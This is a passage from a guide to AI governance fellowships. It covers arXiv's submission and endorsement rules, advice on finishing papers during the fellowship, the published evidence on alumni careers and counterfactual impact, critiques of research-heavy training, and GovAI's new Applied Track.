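A paper arguing that Britain should license AI developers would therefore be unlikely to appear on arXiv before the fellowship ended. arXiv's moderators are more likely to count a systematic comparison of twelve companies' safety policies as research. They might or might not count the liability report as research, and a law journal or the fellowship's website would suit it better.

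On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, notes that a rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit.

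A fellow with one paper is unlikely to reach the limit. But the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits rather than to every author, so a supervisor can't submit papers for three fellows in the same week.

Two other changes matter more to newcomers. Gault (2026) reports that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, where previously an academic email address was enough. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council says the large number of poor papers can delay good ones by days or weeks. Fellows who want their paper on arXiv by their last day should ask for an endorsement in the first month and submit well before the fellowship ends.

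arXiv also objects to "thin papers of narrow scope" and to authors who slice one study into several papers. A narrow question is still fine if the fellow answers it thoroughly, but splitting a ten-week project in two to get a longer list of publications is a bad idea.

### Whether to finish within the term

The Pivotal fellow finished his paper by the end of the nine weeks, but he tells future fellows not to feel pressure to do the same, because most of his cohort finished afterwards. He sees the research mainly as a way to learn and to get feedback from experts. The ERA supervisor puts more weight on finishing, and advises fellows who need a finished product to decide which of their projects matters most and to spend little time on the next until the first is done or on track.

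Pivotal's figures don't show how many fellows finish within the fellowship itself. Pivotal says that most fellows complete a paper or report, but also that about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions, so many may have finished during those. A fellow with six more months of funding and mentorship loses little by missing the first deadline. A fellow without an extension has to finish on evenings and weekends around a new job, with no weekly meeting to keep the work moving.

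GovAI fellows should therefore plan to finish something by the last day, even if it is only the short report, and leave any journal article for later. They can apply for jobs before the article is finished. The Pivotal fellow held back from some applications because he thought a completed paper would make him a stronger candidate, and he now considers that a mistake.

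## What is known about results, and the case against the format

A fellowship can succeed in three ways. The fellow may finish research that somebody uses, or go on to a career in AI governance. The programme may also have counterfactual impact, meaning that it led to something that would not have happened otherwise. A fellow who joins a ministry might have got the same job without the programme.

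Programmes mostly publish figures about careers, and little about whether anyone used the research. Their evidence of counterfactual impact comes almost entirely from asking alumni.

### Research that somebody used

No programme appears to have published data linking the questions its fellows chose to what happened afterwards. A research manager could collect such data with little work by saving every proposal and checking a year later whether the fellow had finished and whether the intended audience had read the result.

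The closest thing to evidence on results is a list, published by IAPS, of twelve fellows from 2024 with their projects and next jobs. Three of them, Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova, did their projects with The Future Society and then took jobs there. The think tank was contributing to the EU's code of practice and running a consultation before the Paris AI summit. This suggests that a fellow who works on something an organisation already needs has a good chance of being hired by it. But three people are very few, and their earlier experience may have got them both the project and the job. Others on the list, such as Christopher Covino at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, carried on with what they were doing before.

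ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names the employers of 27 of more than 200 former fellows, which shows where some successful alumni went but not how many succeeded. It also includes a rare comment on the use of research, from a 2025 fellow who says advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led them to focus on getting a paper called *Deep Ignorance* to people at frontier AI companies.

### Where alumni work

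GovAI says about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields (including AI safety outside governance). GovAI doesn't say how many people the figure covers, how many it couldn't trace, or what makes a role "longer-term".

The figure also describes a smaller programme than today's. GovAI published it in early 2026, when a year had passed only for people who finished by about the beginning of 2025. Later cohorts have been much larger and may not be as successful.

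For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and recorded whether they had done another fellowship before or after. The table shows the programmes most relevant here, along with MATS, which works mainly on technical AI safety.

| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
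|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine fellowships is designed to be much more senior than the rest. A commenter thought this was normal, reasoning that if a fellowship is money and mentorship for changing careers, some people will need about three months of it and others about six.

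The commenter's reading seems more plausible for GovAI, where only 12 of the 118 did another fellowship. Some repeat fellows aren't struggling to enter the field. Before his IAPS fellowship, for example, Jamie Bernardi had been a GovAI fellow and had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI courses. Repeat fellowships mainly hurt other applicants, because each one takes a place that a newcomer could have had.

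The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because people still on a fellowship had not had time to do another. LinkedIn also misses anyone who doesn't list their fellowship there.

Clay separately estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He didn't formally define such work and calls the result a rough indication. His estimate is consistent with GovAI's 60%, which excludes temporary jobs and AI safety work outside governance.

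Programmes' success rates can't be added together, because some people attend more than one programme. Clay found 13 links between GovAI and ERA. Iyngkarran Kumar, for example, forecast the number of large AI models as a GovAI fellow, and ERA also lists him among its alumni. Both programmes can count his career as a success, but at most one can be wholly responsible for it.

### What would have happened otherwise

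In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, reported for 2024, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had accelerated their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. GovAI gives no sample size or response rate with these figures.

A year gained from three months' work would be an excellent return, but respondents had to guess how their careers would have gone without the programme. Someone who assumes they would have gone to ERA instead will give a much lower estimate than someone who assumes they would have stayed in their old job. Alumni who are grateful to a programme, or doing well, may also be more likely to answer.

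MATS (2026) analysed 123 replies to its own alumni survey. It warns that the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats them as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps the person who has it, but it helps the field less if it only moves that person ahead of an equally good candidate.

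In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the public evidence from 17 talent programmes. ERA was among them, but GovAI, IAPS and Pivotal were not. The evaluator found that:

- none of the 17 had published a comparison with people who didn't take part;
- none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began;
- two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims;
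- one had published its full cost per outcome.

The evaluator divides counterfactual impact into two questions: whether the fellow would have reached the job without the programme, and whether the employer would otherwise have found somebody equally good. If the answer to either is yes, the programme has moved a person around rather than added one to the field. Alumni surveys address only the first question. The second requires asking employers, which none of the 17 appeared to have done.

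### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The audit proposes a study that would need no new survey. Programmes score their applicants and accept those above some cut-off. Scores are imprecise, so the last few people accepted and the first few rejected should be about equally able. If considerably more of the accepted group are working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Much of the career information is on LinkedIn, but programmes would need past applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their scores.

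The main difficulty is that the cohorts are small. Suppose GovAI compared the 20 lowest-ranked fellows of one cohort with the 20 best applicants it turned away, and found 12 of the fellows (60%) and eight of the others (40%) in AI governance jobs. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 50. To detect a 20-point difference reliably, GovAI would need nearly 100 people in each group. The evaluator therefore suggests pooling several programmes, which would give a clearer answer about fellowships in general but not about any one of them.

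One commenter, who works with the training programme ML4Good, said that the programme runs mainly for its best three participants out of 15, and that the study would provide no information about them. The evaluator answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, so the study could help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

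Rejected applicants can also join other programmes. If the applicants GovAI narrowly rejects go to ERA, the study compares GovAI with ERA rather than with no fellowship. That comparison is still useful to an applicant with two offers, but it would make fellowships as a whole look less effective than they are.

A MATS staff member replied that the programme's main goal is to get strong people into AI safety quickly, even if many would have got there eventually. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. The staff member also objected to another commenter's suggestion that MATS choose between good applicants by lottery for one round. He said that the mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that with perhaps only a few years until AI matches general human ability,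 MATS couldn't risk a weaker cohort.

These are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but they don't apply to the evaluator's proposed study, which would use past applications and wouldn't affect who gets a place. The study could also measure whether entry was faster, by comparing how long each group took to find a first job. The MATS staff member said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, had investigated the programme's impact in detail but never published the results. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, GovAI's one-year and 50% estimates are best read as a sign that its alumni valued the fellowship.

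### Many researchers and few supervisors

A critic of AI safety training programmes counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in 2025, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. Yet leaders in the field mostly told the critic that non-research roles were a higher hiring priority. The critic worried that employers hire managers and advocates from among former research fellows, who may have been selected for the wrong skill.

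A commenter with long experience of hiring disagreed. He said he could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't teach a business graduate enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and the critic conceded the point. Their argument is weaker for AI governance, where a job may depend more on knowing how a ministry works than on mathematics.

A spring 2026 review of the field's talent needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships that year, and put the number finishing governance and policy programmes in the mid-hundreds. According to the review, governance organisations publish almost nothing about whom they need to hire. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, estimates that the field of AI safety governance has roughly 500 people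 in 45 organisations. Governments and companies employ many more people on AI policy, but a field of 500 can't absorb several hundred newcomers every year for long unless it grows very fast.

Newcomers also need supervision. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical AI safety. They described a shortage of senior people who could mentor others. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision, and they rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a reference from a colleague they know. A supervisor's good opinion may thus help a fellow more than the paper does, which is another reason to choose a question the supervisor cares about.

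GovAI acknowledges the shortage. Its autumn 2026 job advertisement, *Talent Program Manager*, lists research supervisors first among the experienced people the field needs most. GovAI has coped so far partly by using outside supervisors, which it says became easier as fellows' skills grew. It has published nothing on whether these supervisors give fellows as much time as its own researchers would.

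### Small, safe questions

A fellow who needs a finished paper and a good reference within three months has an incentive to choose a question that is certain to work, and the usual advice on choosing a finishable question encourages this. If hundreds of fellows do this every year, the field may get many straightforward comparisons of laws and few attempts at its hardest problems. This worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether fellows choose smaller questions than they otherwise would.

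Employers disagree about whether fellowships should be longer. Some of those MATS interviewed said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

The interviewees also described "research taste" as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They meant the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects well and set priorities without constant guidance. They were talking about technical research, but GovAI looks for much the same judgment in its applicants. Choosing a question, even a small one, gives a fellow practice in this skill that receiving one from a supervisor does not. A modest question that the fellow picked and defended may therefore be better training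 than an ambitious one that somebody else designed.

For governance, MATS's interviewees recommended placing people in government agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, where they would take part in real policy processes. They thought this far more valuable than isolated projects. The three IAPS fellows who joined The Future Society are a good example. But MATS held only a few interviews about governance, and the interviewees were judging what gets people hired, which may differ from what produces the best research.

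### Policy papers that nobody reads

One criticism is that governance research has too few readers to matter. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA writes, "Most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper." He argues that companies and governments already ignore well-known safety measures, so another proposal adds little. He estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He also thinks policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, which goes against researchers' instinct to look for something new.

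*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts by an advocate at the Center for AI Policy in Washington, makes a similar case and estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate. Its author considers most governance research too abstract to help in politics and describes good policy ideas as "orphaned" because nobody has worked them out in detail or promoted them.

Both writers worked for organisations that do advocacy, and CeSIA's head tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He also accepts that research is the right response to questions that are still open. Neither writer gives figures on how many people read policy papers or act on them. A grantmaker quoted in the talent review said that advocates rarely find out which of their efforts worked, so it isn't clear that a fellow would do more good by switching to advocacy.

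The criticism is still useful for choosing a question. Like the ERA supervisor, the Washington advocate recommends drafting actual policy documents, partly because this forces the author to make decisions. When the Center for AI Policy drafted a model law, people kept asking which government department would run the proposed office. The team had at first given this too little thought, and learned from staff at NIST, the standards agency, that NIST didn't want an enforcement role.

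Several of the ideas that nobody has followed up are about the right size for a fellowship. In 2020, for example, GovAI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. The advocate knew of nobody who had since drafted a clause that a company could put in its charter. A corporate lawyer could probably do that in ten weeks, and even an unfinished attempt, such as a list of the documents a company would have to amend, would help the next person.

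### GovAI's Applied Track

GovAI responded to the demand for people other than researchers by creating an Applied Track for non-research projects, which first ran in summer 2026. Its fellows receive the same salary and attend the same kinds of seminars as those on the Research Track. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026), the organisations that proposed projects for the first round included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Projects have included organising a series of events, designing a course for policymakers and managing a policy engagement project.

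One past project was a series of memos for policy that officials were still developing. A Research Track fellow might write something similar, but somebody had asked for these memos. An applicant who wants an audience from the first day and doesn't mind giving up the choice of question may therefore prefer the Applied Track, even if they like research.

The track doesn't solve the shortage of supervisors, since somebody at the partner organisation still has to guide the fellow. It is also too new for anyone to know where its fellows will be working a year later. In its job advertisement, GovAI asks the person it hires to test whether each new route like this "moves talent better than the alternatives".
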